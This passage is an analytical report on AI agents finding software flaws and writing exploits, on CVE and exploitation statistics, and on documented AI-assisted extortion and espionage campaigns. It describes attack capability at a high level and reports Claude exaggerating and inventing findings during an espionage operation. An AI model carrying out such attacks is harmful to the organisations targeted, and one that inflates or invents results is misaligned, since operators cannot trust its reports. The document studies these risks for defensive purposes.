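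One person's experience is weak evidence, and planting a few false clues among many true ones protects someone much less than leaving no true ones. A woman who has changed her name and moved to another city to escape a violent partner may have closed her accounts years ago and asked her family never to mention her. She would also have good reasons not to let a research team compile everything it could find about her in one file. An agent might fail completely in her case, or it might find her through a cousin who forgot her request, and there is no way to estimate from the published experiments which is more likely.

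## Tests of AI at finding software flaws

Researchers can often check whether an agent has found a real software flaw by running the program and seeing if it fails. They don't need the volunteers or confirmed identities that studies of deanonymization and profiling require.

### Why flaws last for decades

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers, contains roughly 40 million lines of code. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need about a hundred working years to read it once, and programmers would rewrite much of it in that time. Few people are good at reading code for flaws, and most of them have chosen to examine well-known software.

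Researchers also have to know where to look. Thomas Ptacek explains in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that flaws are more common in the code that handles data from outside than in the obvious places, such as the code that stores passwords. A researcher has to follow that outside data through the whole program.

Programmers automated part of the search for flaws years ago with *fuzzing*, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing works badly when a failure requires a rare combination of conditions. FFmpeg, a video library behind nearly every large video service, is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. Fuzzers and human reviewers still missed one of its flaws for 16 years, because ordinary videos never come close to triggering it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026)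 reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the flaw without human help.

The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw combined two small mistakes. The first was normally harmless, and the second looked impossible to trigger without the first, so a reviewer who noticed only one of them could reasonably have dismissed it.

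### Why the task suits agents

Most flaws are variations on mistakes that programmers have made before. Ptacek argues that models have learned the published catalogue of these mistakes from their training data. Anthropic, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), says that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, studies past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody corrected.

Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, are the easiest flaws to confirm because standard tools detect them as the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 reports of such errors from Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine.

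A *logic flaw* is harder to confirm. If the dental booking program shows one patient another patient's file, it doesn't crash, and no tool reports an error. Somebody has to know that patients should see only their own files. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was supposed to do from what it actually did, but they no longer had a near-perfect automated way to check its reports.

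### From one flaw to five hundred

In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before the flawed code reached an official release.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then tested the idea on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that worked without human help to find and patch flaws the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

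Planting flaws lets organizers measure recall, because they know how many there are to find. In ordinary software nobody knows the total, so a long list of discoveries can show that a model is precise but not how much it has missed. However, a flaw invented for a contest may be easier to find than one that has gone unnoticed for twenty years.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, shared code that other programs rely on. The model worked in an isolated environment with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). It then spent two weeks on Firefox and found 22 flaws, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025,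 according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*.

### A thousand attempts on one program

Carlini and colleagues used a simple method to find flaws with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. They ran many copies of the model on the same program, each on a different part of the code, starting with the parts most likely to contain flaws. Each copy worked alone, identifying possible flaws and testing them. A separate copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

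A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The single attempt that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which attempt would succeed. Testing a small program would cost much less. At $20 an attempt, 50 attempts on the dental booking program would cost $1,000.

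The researchers said they had found thousands more serious flaws, but could describe very few because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. They published cryptographic fingerprints of the documents describing the few unpatched flaws and exploits they mentioned without details, so outsiders can later confirm that the documents existed in April. Professional reviewers examined 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98%. They probably saw mostly the reports that the model considered most serious, so the agreement may not extend to the rest.

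According to Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, people later confirmed more than 1,500 of the critical findings, but just under 100 had patches. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes faster progress at Mozilla, whose April release included 271 fixes based on the model's findings, more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

These counts don't prove that Mythos Preview is much better than older models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching may explain part of the increase. When maintainers of the file-transfer program curl tried Mythos Preview on code that other AI tools had already checked, the model reported one low-severity flaw and four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more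 than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them in this area mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

Reducing false alarms matters a great deal when people check a model's reports. People did so in the 2025 test on browser extensions, and most of the model's reports were wrong.

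### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, and Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview a set of known Firefox flaws and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out Firefox's *sandbox*, which keeps a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have had to defeat that too.

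In another test, the researchers ran the models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of a program in ten cases, and the older models in none. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine the pieces into a complete attack.

In several hours, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take over a machine running a certain file-sharing service. The defences that would normally have stopped the attack happened not to apply to that code. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

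Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand attempts it had not turned any of them into a working attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine, and nearly a dozen of these each combined two, three or four flaws.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious may weaken considerably, while "hard barriers" remain important. One of their examples is the random placement of the kernel in memory, which keeps an attacker from knowing where to strike. But the model got past it by finding a second flaw that revealed the location, so even this barrier depends on how hard it is to find another flaw.

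### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a skilled person would need for the security tasks that models can complete alone. In February 2026, it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could not measure its limit. AISI timed experts on only slightly more than a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

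The two companies' models performed similarly. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must complete an attack with many steps. In one range, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps through the network of an imaginary company.

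| Range | Network | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small, weakly defended | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

In the first two ranges, the model began with access to the network and faced no active defences, so the results are little evidence of whether it could have got in from outside or avoided detection. In Zero Energy, AISI had not planted any route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models found their own routes without human help. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such requests.

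Zero Energy is a single network that AISI built for testing. A real bank has old equipment that nobody documented, and staff who may disconnect a machine when they notice something odd. An attacker could also lose weeks of work or go to prison if one noisy step gives the attack away. The ranges show that the technical steps no longer need a skilled person, but they cannot measure how often an attack on a particular company would succeed.

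### Fixes that anyone can read before they arrive

When a developer fixes a flaw in an open-source project, the fix usually appears in the project's public code days or weeks before it is included in a release. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can see what the flaw was. Users were fairly safe because few attackers read every change to every project, and those who did still had to write an exploit.

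Carlini and colleagues tested how well a model can do that second task by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 known, already patched Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while a skilled researcher would traditionally have needed days or weeks. The model referred to published explanations of how to exploit a few of the flaws, so its success rate might be lower for flaws that have only just been patched.

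Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, saw this interval shrink in August 2026. He helps maintain cohttp, a library for building websites, which had a flaw that could let outsiders read files they shouldn't see. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the private report to 11 August and the public fix to 14 August. Madhavapeddy's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) reports that within about ten minutes of the fix becoming public, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He announced the release containing the fix on 22 August, eight days after the fix became public.

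Madhavapeddy infers that automated programs were watching public code for fixes. He may be right, but scanners constantly try common tricks on websites, so the timing of a few requests doesn't prove that anybody had read his fix. His own test is firmer evidence, because his agent produced a working exploit against his server in under a minute.

Some fixes never reach the released versions that people use. Many projects maintain several releases at once, and somebody has to copy each fix from the development version into every release still in use. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searched for fixes that nobody had copied. In the podcast interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he said his results were "in the thousands" and included serious flaws in popular projects. He had not listed them publicly, and a missing fix is dangerous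 only if the released version contains the flaw and attackers can use it there.

According to Nisimi, the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security problem, and the fix often carried the reference number of a security notice. But only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some had set up automatic copying of fixes to old versions and then forgotten to use it. Finding the missing fixes across many projects used to take too much reading to be worthwhile, which happened to protect users of the old versions.

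A release protects users only once they install it. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) describes data on 1,293 companies in which 86% to 97% of the unrepaired serious flaws were more than 90 days old. A company can have a share this high even if it fixes most flaws quickly. If it discovers ten flaws a month, fixes nine of them within a week and ignores the tenth, about 87% of its unrepaired flaws will be over 90 days old after three years. An attacker needs only one of these unrepaired flaws, though, and an AI agent can try them all.

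### When secrecy no longer buys time

Coordinated disclosure relies on a flaw posing little risk while only its finder and the maintainers know about it. Anthropic, for example, generally waits up to 90 days after a report, plus another 45, before publishing details. This worked because someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

If ten groups were running agents on the same program, and each had a 3% chance per month of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would find it within three months would be about 60%. This example uses invented figures and treats the groups' searches as independent. If the groups used the same model and it tended to overlook the same things, the chance would be lower.

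Madhavapeddy argues that a rumour can be enough to reveal a flaw. Before examining the cohttp problem in detail, he told an agent only what general kind of flaw to look for. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model anyone can download, found several related flaws. He also cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues on 15 known flaws. Their GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the published descriptions and one (7%) when it did not.

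Newer models can find flaws without a description, but a hint still lowers the cost of the search. The successful attempt on OpenBSD cost under $50, but all thousand attempts cost nearly $20,000 because nobody knew where the flaw was. A mailing list question that mentioned the right part of the code could save an attacker most of the difference.

Secrecy still has some value, because it leaves attackers with the search that takes more work, and publishing every flaw immediately would help the least capable attackers most. But maintainers need more time to deal with flaws just as secrecy is delaying attackers less. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something worth examining.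 The wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks.

A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites, shows how long a repair can take after a quick discovery. Researchers at the security company Wiz used AI to find the flaw on 19 August 2026, and within two days they had confirmed that an outsider could use it to run code on WordPress sites. According to their timeline, which Willison reproduces, they reported it on 24 August, the PHP team acknowledged the report on 21 September, and patches appeared on 21 October. The flaw stayed secret for almost all of the eight weeks between the report and the patches, but then it leaked, and exploits were already circulating the night before the patches came out.

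### A barrier that is mathematical

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of *factoring*, or finding the two large prime numbers multiplied together to make a key. Researchers measure progress by factoring public challenge numbers, and in 2020 they factored one 829 bits long.

Some of the work behind such a result is engineering, like adapting existing software to faster chips. Cheaper labour can help with the engineering, but the computation required still grows steeply with the length of the key.

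The standard formula for the running time of the best known factoring method suggests that breaking a 1024-bit RSA key takes about 200 times as much computation as breaking an 829-bit one. A 2048-bit key, the usual size for RSA on websites, takes more than 200 billion times as much as the 829-bit key. Better programming might make the software several times faster, which could make a 1024-bit key affordable to break but would make no practical difference to a 2048-bit key. Breaking a 2048-bit key would take a better mathematical method or a large quantum computer.

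## Statistics on flaws disclosed and flaws exploited

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but a flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. The number of flaws disclosed more than doubled in 2026. The number confirmed to have been exploited rose much less, and analysts disagree about whether a larger increase will follow.

### A hundred thousand CVEs

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Less than two months earlier, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) had reported a projection of 96,000 for the whole year.

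The total varies by source. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, gives 93,450 as of 9 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Four days of new entries could hardly account for a gap of more than 6,500, so the sources probably use different counting rules, perhaps for entries later withdrawn.

CVE submissions to the US government's National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability figures, attributes part of the growth in CVEs to a change that allowed more organizations to issue CVE numbers. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year before, close to the 2020–2025 average.

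Then the growth sped up. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, Rosendahl (2026) of Talos, Cisco's security research group, counted more than 70,000 CVEs by the end of September, an increase of 105% in a year. Most of the acceleration therefore came after March, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Easier discovery of flaws would explain such a sudden change better than a gradual increase in the number of organizations issuing CVEs.

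Microsoft's figures show the same timing. The company releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month, known as Patch Tuesday. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) gives Talos's counts, and *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (Slashdot, 2026) reproduces those of the news site The Register.

| Patch Tuesday, 2026 | Flaws, by Talos's count | Flaws, by The Register's count |
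|---|---|---|
| Monthly average before June | about 100 | |
| June | | 206 |
| July | | 622 |
| September | 975 | 974 |
| October | 1,415 | |

The Register's count of 622 flaws was a record when it was published, and it is lower than Talos's figures only because it is for July. For September, the only month both counted, the totals differ by one flaw. Counts can differ more when some include flaws that Microsoft fixed earlier in the month, or flaws in other companies' code that Microsoft distributes.

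Dontje says most of the new entries describe old mistakes in well-known products. Greig says a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, account for many of them. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in one month. The dental booking program has probably added nothing to the total, because nobody has used an agent to search it for flaws. The surge in CVEs is therefore poor evidence about rarely used software, which lack of attention protected most.

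### Flaws with confirmed attacks

By Rosendahl's count, CISA's additions to KEV, its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, grew by 37% over the year in which CVEs grew by 105%. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) gives a later count of 324 additions by 27 November, up 45% from 224 in 2025. Additions had already grown by 30% the year before. Another year at that rate would have brought them to about 291, so only about 33 of the 324 are above the earlier trend.

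Google's threat researchers, who keep a separate count, found a larger increase. Greig reported that they recorded attacks on 141 different flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6, or about 67%.

By Dontje's count, attackers had used three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws, or 0.3%. A small share can be misleading, though, because it falls whenever discoveries grow faster than attacks. Suppose researchers disclose 5,000 flaws in a month and attackers use 50 of them. If those numbers later rise to 10,000 and 75, the share drops from 1% to 0.75%, but defenders face attacks on 50% more flaws.

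The share exploited is also low for flaws that AI found. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and knew of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 1.6%, which is too wide a range to show whether attackers use AI-found flaws less often than other flaws.

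### Faster use of published flaws

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists, and an *n-day* is one they use after it has become public. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days in Google's count rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the monthly totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026, so the number of n-days nearly tripled.

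Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. It suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and turn the difference into an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview did something similar when it wrote exploits for patched Linux flaws. Google's count doesn't show whether attackers are doing this, because it records which flaws they used, and an exploit seldom reveals who or what wrote it.

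Attackers used 22 zero-days in August, up from an average of about nine a month from January to July. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and the figures may still change. In its review of zero-days in 2025, Google warned that it tracks only some attacks and revises its numbers as it discovers past attacks.

The kinds of flaw have also changed. Of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found, 50% allowed *remote code execution*, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of other CVEs. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group rated above medium.

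Google thinks much of this difference comes from where researchers point their agents, since they tend to target important systems rather than scan broadly. Public records often don't mention that AI found a flaw, so the AI group is incomplete. Google counted just over 1,500 flaws in AI products themselves, a small part of the year's total, and has confirmed attacks on only a handful.

In February, an agent built by Hacktron AI was credited with finding a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human help. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week. Google describes such cases as an early indicator and does not yet call them a trend.

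The security company Rapid7 measured the same delay for serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026. Attacks began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked happened within the first week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The three-day average may be a median, because a few slow cases among the other 29% would push the mean well above three days.

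Of the 43 newly exploited flaws in Rapid7's figures, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user. The figures exclude the thousands of flaws that attackers left alone. A company that takes a week to install a patch is usually not attacked through the flaw it fixes, but the company cannot tell beforehand which flaws attackers will exploit.

A larger sample gives similar results. The security company CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) describes 332 exploited CVEs that the company tracked on its users' servers from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers tried to exploit 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. The two companies selected their flaws differently, so the gap between CrowdSec's 63% within a week and the other company's 71% doesn't show that attackers have become faster.

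Rapid7 also found that 8% of the threat reports it tracked described attacks in which AI played an operational part. The share among all attacks could be higher, because investigators rarely recover an attacker's conversations with a chatbot, or lower, because attacks that used AI are more likely to be written up. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and AI helped to carry out the attack. Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence work, said that company boards often confuse the boom in discovery with a boom in exploitation, "which hasn't materialized."

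### Linux and curl

Through much of the Linux 6 series, each kernel release fixed roughly 500 CVEs. Linux 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and Linux 7.2 more than 1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. People were using AI to search parts of the code that programmers rarely revisit. Many of the flaws they found were minor ones in obscure hardware drivers, so the kernel did not become three times as dangerous. Linux developers also give a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security, so their counts are higher than those of projects with stricter criteria.

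Some of the reports and proposed fixes were wrong or pointless, and a person had to read them to find out which. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote "We are completely overwhelmed" and estimated that between a third and a half of 648 changes he handled for one release were low-priority work prompted by AI.

The lead developer of BPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small restricted programs, told Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, that fixes were arriving faster than new reports. In November Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true" and that things might be starting to improve, but he thought most other areas had not reached that point, Slashdot reported. If fixes outnumber new reports, the backlog shrinks, even if people are finding as many flaws as before. In the same week another kernel developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, announced that he would review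 less code because AI-generated submissions had filled his inbox.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes how reports of flaws in the software changed. Curl, which has billions of installations, used to pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting flaws, to persuade people to spend time looking for them. Language models then made it possible to write a plausible report without looking for a flaw. One such report described a nonexistent function and a crash that had never happened. Reading these reports exhausted the developers, and they ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

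The reward was meant to pay for scarce labour, but it had attracted reports that took almost no labour to write. Later, with no reward on offer, reports again arrived in large numbers, and their quality was much better. Stenberg says that AI is now excellent at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug threatens anyone's security. His team takes a few hours to a few days to assess each report. Better reports take longer because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. Fixing the bug is usually quick.

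VulnCheck gives figures for one source of these reports, a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. Of 34 published reports about curl, its developers confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. They confirmed 24% of the 25 reports they had assessed. Some of the rejected reports may still describe real bugs.

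Stenberg also cites an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers spend half an hour checking each finding would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about nine cents to produce it. A maintainer has to consider every finding, but an attacker who needs only one working flaw can stop checking after finding it.

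### What the counts leave out

A CVE count weights trivial and disastrous flaws equally. The PHP flaw that left WordPress sites open to attack added one to the year's 100,000 CVEs, as did each minor flaw in an old Linux driver. Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious than earlier ones. If so, the doubling in CVEs overstates the growth in danger.

Duplicate reports bias the CVE count in the opposite direction. People who run similar tools on the same program often find the same flaw, which normally receives only one CVE. The count therefore understates how often people find flaws, and so an attacker might find one that is still secret sooner than the count suggests.

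Anthropic's public ledger of its discoveries listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in early November, out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait for attention. Part of the increase may reflect record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. The ledger also marked 217 findings as fixed, which VulnCheck calls a staggering failure. But VulnCheck itself lists 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice as many, so the ledger probably doesn't yet record every fix.

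Counts of exploited flaws have a different weakness, because an attack can be recorded only if somebody notices it. Large companies employ people to watch their networks, but a dental practice does not, so if an attacker quietly copies its patient files, the flaw the attacker used may never appear in any catalogue.

*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) shows how much a catalogue can miss. OpenEMR is free medical records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use. VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November and then set up decoy servers running the software in seven countries. The first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight different flaws, and the attackers stole database passwords and installed programs that would let them return.

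On 4 December, CISA's KEV catalogue listed none of the eight flaws. CISA has long required reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy before listing a flaw, and it uses the catalogue mainly to tell US government agencies what to patch first. VulnCheck added all eight to its own catalogue, which has looser rules. Zero Day Clock, which combines several such catalogues, had 674 listings for the first eight months of 2026, or about 84 a month. KBY's total implies about 30 a month for CISA's catalogue alone.

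The OpenEMR attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so a few attackers may have been responsible for all of them. The targets were decoys with no real patient records, so the attacks show only that somebody tried the flaw. Even so, they came about a day after disclosure, against the kind of neglected software that used to be protected because attackers had little attention to spare for it.

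A catalogue also records the date a flaw was listed, which can be long after the first attack. Rosendahl found that about a third of the KEV flaws had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier. Those attacks depended on organizations that had not installed old patches. Among flaws with 2026 numbers, CISA listed 29% on the day the CVE appeared, compared with 27% in 2025. That share would probably have risen more if attackers had been using many more flaws before anyone else knew of them.

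### Whether attacks will catch up

Beek and the Talos analysts think that flaws are being found faster than attackers can use them. On this view, attackers already had thousands of published flaws and plenty of companies that had not patched them, so another 50,000 flaws make little difference to how many attacks they can carry out. They still have to choose victims, avoid arrest and turn access into money. The steady share of old flaws in the KEV catalogue supports this explanation, because an attacker who can get in through a flaw from 2024 has little reason to pay for a new one.

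Exploitation may instead be lagging behind discovery. Roughly two-fifths of the year's CVEs appeared after the end of August, so attackers have had little time to use them. Many of the flaws AI has found also remain private or unpatched. Meanwhile, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) reported in November that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks. The near-tripling of n-days and the 22 zero-days in August could be the start of a rise in exploitation.

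CrowdSec's data weakens one version of this argument. Attacks on 85% of the exploited flaws in its sample began within a month of publication, which suggests that most flaws left alone for several months will stay that way. But the sample ends in mid-2026, so it cannot include late attacks on the newest flaws. The attackers in it also mostly had to choose a few flaws to work on, whereas an attacker with cheap agents could go back through the old ones.

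Public exploit code gives some idea of what attackers have available. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 40% higher than the 2025 total, which is much closer to the growth in the KEV catalogue than to the growth in CVEs. But many of the items contained no exploit code, and fake exploits written by AI have become common for well-known flaws. The count also excludes private exploits, including any that attackers' own agents write.

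The two explanations predict different things about flaws of the same age. Researchers could take every flaw disclosed in September 2025 and in September 2026, follow each group for a year, and compare how many flaws in each group attackers had used after a week, a month and six months. If discovery has outpaced attackers, the counts should stay fairly close, even though the second group is much larger. If exploitation is lagging, the count for the second group should keep rising at ages when the count for the first had nearly stopped. Reporting serious flaws separately would keep the many minor ones from hiding a change.

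Decoys running little-used software would help too, because they detect attacks that victims would never notice. Regular counts of victims would also help, because every catalogue lists a flaw once, whether attackers used it on one company or ten thousand. Rapid7 recorded 55 ransomware incidents at government bodies in the ten countries with the most reports, up from 48 in the previous quarter. An increase of seven could easily be chance, and ransomware gangs often get in with stolen passwords rather than through software flaws. To connect such incidents with easier discovery of flaws, investigators would have to publish how each attacker got in and, where they can tell, whether AI wrote the exploit.

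## Reported cases of AI-assisted attacks and exposures

A company that runs an AI model can often see what its customers asked the model to do, so AI companies are unusually well placed to report on AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts. A well-documented case proves that an attack happened, but not how often such attacks happen, and it gives only indirect evidence of what the attacker would have done without AI.

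### One extortionist, seventeen organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organizations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied their data and threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms ranging from $75,000 to about $500,000.

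The agent helped break into the networks. It also read and sorted the stolen files, studied each victim's finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote threats that mentioned the victim's budget and legal obligations. It suggested blackmailing individuals whose details were in the files, such as an organization's donors. Carlini and colleagues had found such close reading too expensive to use on a person chosen at random, but a possible ransom of $75,000 would cover the cost of a great deal of it.

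Gangs were stealing data and demanding ransoms long before language models existed, so a skilled team could probably have attacked the same organizations. Anthropic believes AI let one person do a team's work. If an expert would otherwise have needed two weeks per victim, which is only a guess, 17 victims would have taken almost eight months. In the report, Anthropic doesn't name the victims or say whether anyone paid, and the sample ransom notes are simulations it made for illustration.

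The same report describes a chatbot marketed to romance scammers. It wrote emotionally convincing messages in several languages and had more than 10,000 monthly users. Schneier and Raghavan had predicted in 2023 that chatbots would do this kind of work. The number of users is weak evidence of how much harm was done, because some may only have been curious and nobody counted the victims.

### Spies who delegated most of the work

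In September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a stolen database, and the human operator spent five to 20 minutes.

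If people had to do only 10% to 20% of their previous work, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because someone also had to build the system that coordinated the agents, and people had to check what the agents reported. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

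Outsiders can do little to check the estimate, because the report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could compare with their own records. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere.

The group was well funded, and its targets had always been worth an expert's time. Without AI, it would probably have attacked some of the same organizations, but fewer at once. The case is therefore good evidence that AI lets spies do more, but weaker evidence that small, neglected targets have lost their protection. The extortion case comes closer to supporting the second claim, because religious institutions were probably not a priority for many expert hackers.

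### Activists, students and gangs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers ranged from a Russian espionage group to a single political activist, and nearly all used models weaker than Anthropic's best.

The activist, a French speaker, attacked European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen *API keys*, codes that let a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense. The cost of AI labour in Carlini and colleagues' formula was therefore close to zero for this attacker.

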